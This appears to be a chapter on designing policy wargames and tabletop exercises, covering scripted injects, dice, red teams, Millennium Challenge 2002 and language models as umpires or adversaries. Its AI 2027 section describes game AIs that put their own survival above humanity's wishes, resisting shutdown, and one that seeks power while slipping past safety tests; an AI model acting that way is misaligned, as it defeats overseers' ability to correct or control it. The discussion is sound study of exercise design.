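Viral Uplift had more players than either of these, with 119 across ten exercises. The scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), combined the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic, with a race among governments and other groups to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The accident and the race call for different responses, because disease surveillance helps with an outbreak whatever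 its cause but does little to stop a government from secretly developing a weapon.

### How designers steer players

A designer who controls every event can lead players towards a conclusion without intending to. An unusually well-documented example is a Day After exercise on cyberattacks, which RAND researchers ran six times in 1995 with more than 170 participants in total. In the scenario, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia around the year 2000 and attacked American and Saudi information systems.

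For *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) built their scenario by gradually adding stronger cyberattacks while reducing the conventional fighting. They deliberately concentrated the threats they had come across, at the high end of severity, into one short period. Because they were studying only American defences, when they chose between a Saudi and a Chinese scenario they considered that the Chinese one would tempt players more to discuss American cyberattacks on the enemy.

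Most groups came to see the threat as more serious during the exercise. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) say in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* that participants took the danger more seriously the more they learned and debated. Learning may explain part of the change, since many arrived knowing little about the subject. But an afternoon of unusually severe cyberattacks would probably alarm people even if the real danger were small. To separate the two explanations, RAND would have needed another group that learned the same facts about computer networks without playing through the crisis.

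Outsiders can criticise these choices because the researchers disclosed them. That is not possible for the secret incident in the 2024 exercise that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led at Microsoft's offices. Organisers could reduce this problem by publishing a script after its last use, without technical details that attackers could use.

Another way to limit steering is to combine exercises with other evidence. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on observations from five RAND exercises, interviews and a review of earlier research to study how businesses and civil society could help manage the risks of advanced AI. If a proposal comes up only in the exercises, the scenario may have prompted it.

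### When the script ignores the players

Suppose one group responds to the Los Angeles attack by advising the president to mobilise forces against China, while another advises him to call Beijing and offer to share evidence. In Robot Insurgency, both groups then hear that AI agents are responsible, and both decide that they need China's help. The second group should be in a much better position than the first, which may have just brought two nuclear powers close to war, but both get the same scripted briefing.

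This wastes much of the reveal's value. Discovering that they have blamed the wrong country could teach players to be careful about acting before they know who attacked, but the lesson is weaker if the mistake has no consequences in the game. The facilitator can ask players to imagine the consequences, as RAND's closing discussion allows, but a Chinese ambassador who refuses to take their call would make the point more forcefully.

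The designer can fix this without a full wargame. The control team could write three openings for the second turn, one for groups that confronted China, one for groups that sought its help and one for groups that did neither. The agents would still be responsible in each, so the main surprise would stay the same. The number of versions grows quickly with more decisions. Three choices at each of three points would require 27 endings, and most groups would never see most of them.

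If the second turn nearly always makes things worse, experienced players also have a reason to recommend drastic action early. Players in Robot Insurgency said that uncertainty about further attacks would already push them towards more aggressive responses and more disruptive preventive measures. In a real crisis the next attack might never come, but players who know an exercise's format can be fairly confident that something bad will happen in about an hour.

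Designers should therefore sometimes write a second turn in which the danger proves smaller than it seemed. After advising the president to shut down half the country's data centres, the players might learn that the supposed attack on Los Angeles was a faulty software update. They would then have to explain the shutdown to the public and decide how to reverse it. If a series of exercises never includes a false alarm, players get no practice at recognising when they have overreacted.

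### The case for a fixed script

In the 1990s, Millot and colleagues at RAND considered a less scripted design, in which one team would play the United States and another would play a new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might develop differently, which would make the players' proposals hard to compare, and because running the games would take up the time of researchers who were supposed to be observing.

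This is a good argument when the purpose is research. They wanted to find out what the people who shape policy in Washington thought about nuclear proliferation, so they needed to put the same problem to many of them. If one group faced a nuclear threat and another had already negotiated its way out of it, a difference in their advice could come from the groups or from the situations. With a fixed script, a researcher can at least rule out the situation as the cause.

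But the researchers decided against a questionnaire partly because the answers would depend too much on the wording of the questions. The same objection applies to a scripted scenario, which contains much more wording than a question does. If every group reads that an attack came from an unknown source and might involve AI agents, their answers will be comparable, but they may all reflect what the designers chose to emphasise.

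RAND also gave up some comparability between runs in its later exercises. Molander and colleagues kept revising their cyberattack scenario because they were still working out what the problem was. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency to sharpen the discussion. The players varied much more than the script did. In the third run, nine of the twelve were junior analysts, while in the fourth all eleven were current or former government officials. If the two groups had given different advice, their difference in experience would have been the most obvious explanation, but RAND could not have ruled out the changes to the scenario.

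Comparability matters less in training. Officials practising decision-making gain little from facing the same second turn as last month's group, and they lose the chance to deal with the results of their own choices. An organiser who wants some comparability as well as this practice can give every group the same first turn and adapt the second to the group's choices. The first-turn answers remain comparable because each group gives them before its choices can change the situation.

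A fixed script is most useful when the designers deliberately change one thing. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players of Robot Insurgency might be able to quickly analyse the attack and identify who was behind it. With similar groups and an otherwise unchanged script, RAND could compare the advice of players who have this ability with that of players who do not. If both groups gave much the same advice, rapid attribution would matter less than the players in 2025 believed.

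## Dice, event cards and hidden facts

A scripted event surprises only the players. When a die roll or a shuffled deck determines the event, it also surprises the control team, which has to work out the consequences on the spot.

Chance can enter an exercise at several points. In the ministry's exercise on the stolen AI model, the officials might ask the file-sharing site to take the model down, and a die roll could decide whether the site complies. An event card introduces something no player attempted, such as a power cut or a change of government. A random draw before play starts can also set a hidden fact, such as whether an employee, a foreign intelligence service or the model itself made the copy.

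Cards suit events that can happen only once, such as a particular election, and dice suit events that can recur, such as cyberattacks. If the control team draws one card per turn from a deck of 20, any particular card has a 30% chance of appearing within six turns, and it can't appear twice. If the team instead rolls every turn for an event with a 5% chance, the event has a 26% chance of happening at least once over six turns, and it can happen two turns in a row.

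Players can also decide how often someone rolls. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a post by a game designer who had just tested a forty-player AI exercise called The Endgame, proposes that every new AI model should earn its company money but carry some chance of being dangerous. If that chance were 5%, each release would carry a fairly small risk, but ten releases across the industry would bring the chance of at least one dangerous model to 40%, even though no player chose to run a risk that large. An event card can't produce that kind of surprise, because the players' actions don't cause the event.

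### Drawing the AI's goals

*AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that help build their successors and become superhuman by the end of 2027. In the project's tabletop exercise, players try to steer events from a similar starting point. They take roles such as the US president or the head of an AI company, and one plays the AI. That player randomly draws the AI's goals from a set that includes aligned goals (ones that fit what humans want), misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The other players have to judge the AI by its actions.

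Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which his character became more capable. The dice determined that his character was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if the two conflicted. An AI like this can behave just as a well-meaning one would until somebody tries to shut it down, so the other players may have little evidence of its priorities.

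In another session, the AI's goal was to gain power within some ethical limits. The American companies missed the problem because their safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. A scriptwriter would have had to think of this failure in advance, but here it arose from the mismatch between the AI's goal and the tests.

The draw also makes earlier games a less reliable guide for returning players than a fixed culprit would. Because the AI sometimes has good intentions, players who shut it down at the first odd sign may lose their best source of help.

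However, AI abilities grow at the pace of the *AI 2027* forecast in every session, regardless of the dice, although experts disagree about that pace at least as much as about what an AI would want. A designer could also draw the pace at random and let the players work out from early results whether they have months or decades.

### Clues and shocks

Players can reason towards a hidden fact if it has effects they can observe. Suppose an AI's goals are equally likely to be aligned, mixed or misaligned, and the players know this. They then learn that the AI has passed its company's safety test, and later that it has asked for more computing power than its task needs. With invented but plausible figures for how often each kind of AI would do these things, the odds change as follows.

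| | Aligned | Mixed | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that such an AI passes the test | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Odds after it passes | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| Chance that such an AI asks for extra computing power | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Odds after it also asks | 15% | 38% | 47% |

The table uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the clue if that explanation were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The second step assumes that, for any one kind of AI, passing the test doesn't change the chance that it will request computing power. The clean test result barely changes the probabilities, because most misaligned AIs would pass too. The request changes them much more, because a misaligned AI is five times as likely to make it.

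Players don't need to do these calculations during play. They practise looking for evidence that would distinguish between the explanations, and noticing when a reassuring result would have been the same whichever explanation was true. The debrief can then cover when somebody could first have worked out the truth and who held the missing information.

A random shock offers no such practice. If the power fails in the third turn because the die came up 1, nothing in the second turn could have pointed to it, since the failure had no cause in the game world until the die landed. Players can practise reacting and, if they know shocks are possible, keeping something in reserve. But in the debrief they will find no warning signs that they missed. An exercise can rehearse a failure like Israel's in 1973 only if it contains signs that players could misread.

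A designer can often turn a shock into a hidden fact by rolling the dice earlier. If the control team rolls before play begins and finds that the grid will fail in the third turn, it can put a worrying maintenance report in a player's papers in the first. This takes more writing, because three possible culprits with four clues each require twelve injects, and any one group will see only four of them. Players who miss all four will still experience the reveal as a shock, so the control team should go back over the clues afterwards.

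### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising combines chance, secrecy and human judgement in a game about a race to build advanced AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere have developed it since 2017, first as an unstructured role-play and then with rules. A session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. There are usually four teams, two playing governments such as those of the United States and China and two playing technology companies. A turn goes roughly like this:

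1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything it can think of, and divides its research effort among possible projects.
3. All the teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they may keep their moves secret.
4. The facilitator resolves everything at once, reports secret results privately and describes the new state of the world.

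The research projects are arranged on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

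*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version of the game in which a team rolled one die for each unit of research talent it put into a project. If a project needed at least one six, for example, one die would give a 17% chance of success and four dice would give 52%. Adding talent improved a team's odds but never guaranteed success, and rivals could lower those odds. In one later game, a company openly raced to build AGI, and China responded with cyberattacks and a strike on the company's headquarters. The company had only one unit of talent left to roll with, and the roll failed.

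Avin and colleagues also introduced improbable events without dice, by advising players that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely in reality. Four teams each taking two policy actions per turn make 48 moves over six turns, so a game would contain about five of these. If every move were the most likely one, the game as a whole would be quite unrealistic.

### What happened in 43 games

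*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects what three facilitators learned from almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to twelve players, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Several storylines recurred. Companies raced one another and told governments that safety mattered, while often giving it less priority internally. Governments mostly reacted to problems, with policies that soon went out of date. Countries negotiated international agreements on AI, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was often critical. Governments that were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI. Unexpected crises could also change the course of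 a game.

The game's rules account for some of this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so their finding that companies outpaced governments in most games partly reflects that design. They also concede that the three facilitators, who helped create the game and co-wrote the paper, were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

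The agreements are somewhat better evidence, because the rules didn't require anyone to negotiate one. But they may reflect who was playing. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement worry about catastrophic AI risks. The other groups mostly heard of the game by word of mouth.

Dice don't remove this kind of bias, because a roll can only produce outcomes that somebody has already allowed. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures exercise for animal advocates and found that every run ended in escalation between the United States and China. Since the runs shared a format and an opening built around that rivalry, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

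### How often a rare event turns up

The event that a designer cares about most may never come up. If an event has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance in each run | 4 runs | 20 runs | 43 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 19% | 64% | 89% |
| 1% | 4% | 18% | 35% |

If RAND's control team had rolled for a 10% event in each of the four runs of Robot Insurgency, the chance that no group encountered it would have been about two in three. Over twenty runs the organisers would probably see it at least once, but most players attend only once, and on average 18 of the 20 groups would not encounter it. Even a series as long as the 43 games of Intelligence Rising would more likely than not pass without a 1% event.

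Inflating the odds would let more groups face the event, but it could also mislead players about how likely the event is. At 50%, about half the groups would face it, but an official who played three times would have an 88% chance of meeting it at least once, against 27% at the true odds, and might reasonably conclude that such events are common. Working through a scenario can make it seem likelier even when the odds are accurate. The designers of Intelligence Rising made a similar trade-off when they deliberately set AI progress faster than their own median estimate. This brings players to the hardest decisions within an afternoon, but it may also leave them expecting AI to progress too quickly.

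If an exercise makes an event more likely than it really is, researchers can correct for this afterwards by separating the results of runs with the event from those without it. Suppose the event occurs in 10 of 20 runs, and a ministry's plan fails in 8 of those 10 but in 1 of the other 10. The raw failure rate is 9 in 20, or 45%. If the event's real chance is 10%, the plan should fail about 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17% of the time. If nobody knows the real chance, the organisers can report the failure rates with and without the event, 80% and 10%, and let readers choose the weighting.

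Players can't easily reweight their memories, so the organisers should at least tell them in the debrief that the event came up five times as often as anyone expects in reality.

Organisers can also use a deck of cards. If they shuffle two event cards with eighteen blanks and deal one card to each of twenty groups, exactly two groups will face the event, while each group's chance beforehand is still 10%. This protects the organisers from an unlucky series, but the other eighteen groups still don't face the event. If every group needs to face an event, the control team should script it and say so afterwards.

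### Settling an argument with a die

Designers can set the odds of an event card before the exercise, but players also invent actions that no designer has prepared for. In a matrix game, a player announces such an action and gives reasons why it should work, and others give reasons why it might not. The group or an umpire uses these arguments to set the odds, and then someone rolls the dice. This simple procedure needs no tables of data, so it suits AI exercises.

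Suppose the ministry's officials ask the file-sharing site to remove the stolen model within an hour. The site's owners live in an allied country and have complied with such requests before, but it is Sunday and the site has only two staff. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) summarises a method from the wargame designer Tom Mouat in which everyone estimates the odds independently and reveals their estimates simultaneously. Five officials might show 30%, 50%, 60%, 60% and 80%. The median, 60%, becomes the chance of success, so the officials need a 9 or higher on a twenty-sided die. They roll a 10, so the site removes the model.

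Mouat uses the median in groups of fewer than about twenty because one extreme guess hardly affects it. If the most pessimistic official had said 10% instead of 30%, the average would have dropped from 56% to 52%, while the median would have stayed at 60%. He also records the spread of the estimates, since a range of 30% to 80% reveals a disagreement within the group.

### When an AI sets the odds

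Some organisers now use an AI system as umpire. In an experiment published in October 2026, Epstein tested how much the AI's rulings depend on its instructions. He took 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. The actions came from a fixed script, and each had a stated chance of success, a list of points for and against, and a recorded roll of a twenty-sided die. He kept the rolls the same and changed the umpire.

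The exercise's own rulebook turned the stated chance into a target number:

target = (100 − stated percentage) ÷ 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number

It then added a modifier to the roll, equal to the number of points in favour minus the number against (three at most in either direction), plus an adjustment for the player's resources. In one of Epstein's examples, a player claims a 60% chance, so the target is 9. The die shows 10 and the modifier is 2, for a total of 12, so the action succeeds. Epstein gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it choose its own numbers. It set the target at 12 with no modifier, so the action failed. The player's chance of success was in effect 70% under the rulebook and 45% under Gemini's numbers.

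Epstein compared the rulebook with an AI that could adjust the rulebook's numbers, an AI that chose them freely, and a panel of four AIs that decided by median. He also reran Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 on the same actions to see how often each contradicted itself.

| Who set the numbers | Outcomes changed on a second run: Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The rulebook alone | 0% | 0% |
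| An AI adjusting the rulebook | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| An AI choosing freely | 15.9% | 13.5% |

An AI umpire that starts from a rulebook number is bound to vary less than one without it, so the size of this result is more useful to know than its direction. Without a rulebook number, the same AI reversed about one outcome in seven when it ruled a second time. Swapping one AI for the other raised that share by only about three percentage points, a difference too small to be sure of with nine games.

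The panel of four reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. An organiser who checked only whether the AI was generous or strict overall would have found almost nothing wrong.

Some of the exercise's conclusions were more sensitive to the umpire's rulings than others. All nine games ended with a new condition on releasing AI agents. That result depended on 190 rulings, and it held in the first run with every umpire Epstein tried. Another conclusion, that the next generation of agents would take up its predecessors' work, depended on just 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. Similarly, a single die roll in Intelligence Rising can decide whether the final AI system is safe, and an ending decided that way is poor evidence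 about the strategy that led to it.

The experiment can't show which rulings were right, because the actions had no correct outcomes. Epstein had no comparison with human umpires, who might contradict themselves just as often. Since the scripted players never reacted to a ruling, he measured changes to single outcomes and not to whole games. Still, organisers who think they have removed luck may be wrong. Contrary Research has built an AI-race simulation in which an AI game master decides what happens, without dice. If that game master is like Epstein's unanchored umpires, some outcomes still depend on chance in a way the players can't see.

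### Who chooses the odds, and who sees them

A player who sets the odds of his own action has a reason to exaggerate them. Under Epstein's rulebook, claiming 80% instead of 60% lowers the target roll from 9 to 5, and listing one more advantage can add five percentage points. Other players would need to be able to challenge both the odds and the advantages.

A facilitator can rule faster and has less to gain, but brings personal beliefs to every ruling. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes disagreed about how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe, which is about the most important ruling in the game. Time pressure makes good rulings harder. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise wanted to trust the simulations to respond accurately to players' creative strategies, but found them limited by the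 game master's quick, improvised rulings.

Mouat's method shares the power among everyone at the table, but it takes several minutes per action. It also limits how surprising a ruling can be. His cards run from 10% to 90%, so for a player who accepts the odds, no result can carry more than 3.3 bits of surprise. An action that everyone thinks is absurd still gets a 10% chance, which may be far too high, and something that nobody proposes is never given odds.

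The organisers know the event cards and hidden facts before the exercise, so they can ask outside experts for the odds of each. For actions that players invent, a reasonable compromise is for the facilitator to start with odds from a simple rule, adjust them within set limits and write down the reason before anyone rolls. Someone who did not design the game can then check whether the adjustments all push the odds in the same direction.

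Players who are shown the odds can object before the roll, and they are more likely to accept a bad result if they can see that it was bad luck. Knowing the odds may also discourage them from treating a lucky gamble as a good decision.

But announcing the odds can give away a hidden fact. If the officials try to trace the thief through the company's staff records and the facilitator announces a 5% chance of success, the officials will guess that no employee was involved. Exact odds also remove the deep uncertainty of a real crisis, in which advisers might disagree about whether the chance was 20% or 90%.

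The control team can show the odds for ordinary actions and roll behind a screen for actions that involve a hidden fact. It might ask players to write down their estimates of the odds before each secret roll. In the debrief, players can compare these with the odds the team used to see whether they misjudged the situation or were unlucky.

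## Surprise from a thinking opponent

Unlike a die, an opponent who wants to win has a reason to look for moves the designer never thought of, and keeps looking as the other side adapts. Suppose the ministry's officials respond to the theft of the AI model by ordering searches of every passenger leaving the country. A scripted thief still goes to the airport because that trip is on the events list, but a person playing the thief would notice the searches and upload the model from a café.

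### Playing the enemy and criticising the plan

Military organisations give this job to a red team, but the term covers two kinds of work. Some red teams play the enemy, with their own forces, aims and turns, and try to beat the side called Blue. Others read Blue's plan and attack its assumptions, without making any moves themselves. After the 1973 war, for example, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its own prevailing assessments. AI companies use "red teaming" differently, to mean trying to make a model misbehave before they release it.

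A critic reading the ministry's plan might notice that it depends on the AI company reporting a theft promptly, and ask what would happen if the company's lawyers advised it to wait. Someone playing the thief might never expose that weakness, because he doesn't need it to win. But he might discover that the officials stop checking staff records as soon as a foreign suspect appears, which nobody could learn from reading the plan.

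Critics also work before the exercise, so the control team can turn a doubtful assumption they find into a scripted inject and prepare for it. But an opponent's best move surprises the control team as well as the players, and the adjudicator may have five minutes to decide how it affects the rest of the exercise.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known case of a red team surprising its organisers is Millennium Challenge 2002, which US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August that year. Congress had ordered an experiment on how American forces would fight after 2010. The exercise took two years to plan, cost $250 million, involved 13,000 troops and combined computer simulation with live exercises. In the scenario, set in 2007, a rebel commander in a Persian Gulf country had seized disputed islands and was charging passing ships a toll. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps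 lieutenant general, commanded the Red team against Blue, which represented the United States.

Blue was counting on electronic surveillance, so Van Riper avoided sending orders by radio. In the simulation, he used motorcycle couriers to carry them to the front line and light signals to launch his aircraft, as in the Second World War. When Blue sent an ultimatum that gave Red 24 hours to respond, he knew an attack was coming. By the second day his small boats had found Blue's fleet, and he attacked first.

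A salvo of cruise missiles overwhelmed the fleet's sensors and sank sixteen ships: an aircraft carrier, ten cruisers and five of the six amphibious ships. Small boats, some of them making suicide attacks, then sank another large part of the fleet. In a real war, the missile attack alone would have killed more than 20,000 people.

None of Van Riper's methods was new, but Blue's defeat was closer to a fundamental surprise than a situational one for anyone who believed that better sensors would let Blue see an attack coming.

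Joint Forces Command suspended the exercise, refloated the ships and changed the rules. Red now had to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could destroy them, and had to hold its fire while aircraft brought in paratroopers and marines. Van Riper said officials also banned some of his weapons and ordered him to reveal the location of some of his units. He gave up his role partway through, and Blue won.

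### Was it rigged?

Van Riper said the organisers had turned an honest test into a show of support for ideas the military already held. The best evidence for his view comes from Joint Forces Command, which acknowledged in its own report that it had constrained Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted". A spokesman for the command nevertheless said the exercise had validated all the major concepts under test.

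The organisers said the exercise was meant to do more than show who would win the opening battle. General Peter Pace argued that if Blue was destroyed on the first day and then sat idle, the military would lose thirteen days of experiments. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, who ran the exercise, said that Red had been free in some parts and constrained in others so that the experiment could go ahead. Live units were waiting to practise landings, which they couldn't do if their ships counted as sunk.

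The simulation also helped Red win. Intelligence reached Blue late, software faults weakened the ships' missile defences, and an error placed ships unrealistically close to Red's weapons. The live part of the exercise helped Red too, because Blue's fleet had to stay near Red's shore to avoid real merchant shipping, and the civilian traffic around it limited the use of automated defences.

The restart seems reasonable, but the claim of validation does not. A landing against a defender who isn't allowed to shoot can show whether ships, aircraft and marines coordinate well, but not that they would defeat an enemy. The faults in the simulation don't justify the claim either, because the command could probably have corrected them and rerun the missile attack on the computers, without moving any troops, to see whether the fleet still sank.

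The command made these decisions after the fleet had sunk, when everyone could see which side each option would favour. Even a fair decision would have looked suspicious. Organisers who use a live opponent should therefore decide before play what they will do if a surprise ruins the exercise.

In the ministry's exercise, the person playing the thief might put the model online at 9:40, before the first inject. That would use up the main development of the second half, which the control team had planned for 10:30. A rule written the week before could be as short as this:

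- Only the exercise director can stop play, after checking for a mistake in the rules or the adjudication.
- The early defeat stays in the record as a result of the exercise.
- The players spend half an hour dealing with the consequences.
- The director then resets the situation to 9:30 and tells everyone which moves the thief can no longer make.
- Nobody uses the second run as evidence that the plan stops thieves.

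The schedule has to include time for the third step from the start. This is far easier for a tabletop exercise than it was for Joint Forces Command, since restarting a tabletop takes only half an hour of twenty people's time. If the main purpose is to explore, the director may decide not to reset at all.

### U-boats and kamikazes

A thinking opponent can also reveal what a real enemy is already doing. In early 1942 the Royal Navy set up a tactical unit in Liverpool under Commander Gilbert Roberts, staffed largely by young women from the Women's Royal Naval Service. Roberts and his staff replayed battles between Atlantic convoys and German submarines on a large floor. Officers playing the escort captains looked through gaps in a screen, so they saw only about as much as they would have at sea.

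Roberts was puzzled that U-boats had hit ships in the middle of convoys, since the navy assumed that U-boats fired from outside. He and his staff worked through the possible attacks on the game floor. In the one that fitted, a U-boat approached from behind at night, on the surface, slipped between the columns of ships, fired at close range, then dived and let the convoy pass overhead. The escorts usually responded by searching outwards from the convoy, which took them away from the U-boat. The unit designed a new manoeuvre, codenamed Raspberry, to search close to the convoy and behind it, and taught it to escort officers.

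This is better evidence for gaming than most anecdotes, because others could check the answer against what U-boats were already doing. The U-boat commander Otto Kretschmer had been attacking from inside convoys since 1940. But Roberts started with a clue, the position of the torpedoed ships, and he discovered an existing tactic rather than predicting a new one. It is also hard to say how many ships Raspberry saved, because the Allies were getting better radar and more escorts over the same period.

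Admiral Nimitz made a much broader claim for the games at the US Naval War College, saying that only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise. His remark confuses whether an event had ever come up in a game with whether anyone expected it. If hundreds of officers play the same war in hundreds of ways, nearly everything will come up at some point, even if most of the officers aren't ready for any of it.

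In a fleet exercise in February 1932, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell launched carrier aircraft against Pearl Harbor at dawn on a Sunday and caught the defenders unprepared. Japan did the same in December 1941, with the same result. In August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers off Savo Island in a single night, helped by torpedoes whose range American officers had badly underestimated. At least one of these Japanese attacks very likely surprised someone who had played wargames at the Naval War College.

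Nimitz may have been sincere, since people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they foresaw it. A fair test would use prewar records of the games to count both the wartime events that players anticipated and the many events they anticipated that never happened.

Nimitz's exception for kamikaze attacks is more convincing than his claim that the games anticipated everything else, because he was praising the games and had no reason to invent a gap in them. American officers played both sides. An American playing Japan could send carriers wherever he liked, but was unlikely to order his pilots to crash into ships on purpose. Schelling's argument for games is weakest where both sides share a blind spot like this. Van Riper included suicide boats in his 2002 plan, but less than two years earlier, suicide bombers in a small boat had killed seventeen sailors on the destroyer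 USS Cole.

### A language model plays Russia

Opponents as good as Van Riper are hard to find, but a language model is always available. A wargaming practitioner writes in Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) that models can now write injects and play a "decent (not perfect)" red team, and that this has become fairly normal within about a year.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes one of the fuller tests. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University set fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries against ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. Each turn, the allies had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority. The model had the same scenario information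 and made one decision per turn, which could combine several actions. A gamemaster checked its moves only for obvious errors.

Some of the model's moves were good unscripted injects. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The allies split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

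Over the whole game, though, the model was easy to predict. Participants noticed that it increased the pressure step by step whatever NATO did. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons or did anything disproportionate. Russia experts who reviewed the game found this too rational and would have expected more swings between restraint and sharp, symbolic escalation.

The instructions partly explain this, because they penalised escalation and gave the model no clear objective. If NATO used force, they raised the weight of the Russian defence ministry's views by only 0.1, too little to change the model's behaviour much. The game therefore can't show that language models in general are predictable opponents, particularly since ChatGPT 4.0 was an old model by the time the report came out. No human team played Russia against the same attachés, so Wolfe's judgement that the model forced the kind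 of trade-offs a human team would have rests on the impressions of people who took part in or reviewed the game.

One of the model's errors was useful. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" and cited SOLAS, a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty provides for no such zones. Wolfe lists the citation among the model's inaccuracies but also lists an invented legal framework, apparently the same one, among its successes, because the allies had to debate how to answer a baseless claim that sounded plausible. Real governments also make bad legal claims. By contrast, the players learned only that the model had made a mistake when it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell there.

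### What the opponent wants

Wolfe recommends giving a future AI adversary a clear objective at the start. The advice is sensible, but the objective may change the model's behaviour more than organisers expect.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act for two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version, the players set their own goals, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides backed down again, without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

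Earlier research had led League and Dawson to expect escalation from the start. They report that in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Their own game differed from his in at least two ways: their players had no set goals and could make any move instead of choosing from a menu. With three versions and a few runs of each, they can't say which difference mattered. But one sentence about what Red wanted seems to have affected the game more than a new arsenal did, so a designer who adds such a sentence should test it before the players arrive.

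Payne's simulation also combined thinking opponents with random accidents. In 86% of matches, an accident made at least one action more escalatory than the player had intended. Models whose actions had escalated by accident took this into account afterwards, and one reasoned that it could exploit the fact that the other side might now think it unpredictable. A scripted opponent can't exploit an accident in this way.

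### Do models widen the range of surprise?

There is good evidence that AI models behave alike by default. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), 540 AI agents played a game in which they chose how much to extract. The same cooperative type accounted for 92% of the agents running on Anthropic's Claude, 95% of those on Amazon's Nova and all of those on Meta's Llama. For 141 agents, heavy extraction was the only way to stay solvent and did no harm to others, yet none took the maximum, and between 22% and 32% of them went bankrupt. The experimenters hadn't given the agents varied personalities, so the result may be a poor guide to what models can do when asked for variety.

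Asking models for variety has had mixed results. Older models behaved much the same whether they were told to play a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem. Snow Globe is wargaming software from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, and the CIA helped design games for it. In a trial, the team built a personalised AI assistant for each player from a survey of what the players wanted, and was surprised by how similarly the assistants behaved. The small model they used also tended to recommend diplomacy even when that was out of character.

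For the main game, in April 2025, they switched to a larger model, GPT-4o, and offered six ready-made characters, including a Pacifist and an Aggressor, which did respond in different ways. Three-quarters of the players who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. This is encouraging but very thin evidence, because there were only six players. Three-quarters of six isn't a whole number, so not all of them can have answered, and the figure may mean three people out of four.

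Even so, a conventional suggestion can surprise the person who hears it. A model trained on the standard literature on cyberattacks may generate an idea that every specialist knows but that is new to a treasury official. Models could therefore produce a narrow range of ideas overall and still widen the range for a particular group of players. Snow Globe can also generate injects in response to players' decisions. Using that feature would test this possibility directly, but Brennan and colleagues report no results for it.

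Running a game many times is another way to get variety. League and Dawson estimate in War on the Rocks that AI players can play hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months to play dozens. Even if 95% of a model's games go the same way, a hundred games will almost certainly include an exception. Someone then has to find it among the hundred transcripts and decide whether it is an insight or a blunder. Repetition also helps little with a move that a model almost never makes, such as maximum extraction in the game with 540 agents.

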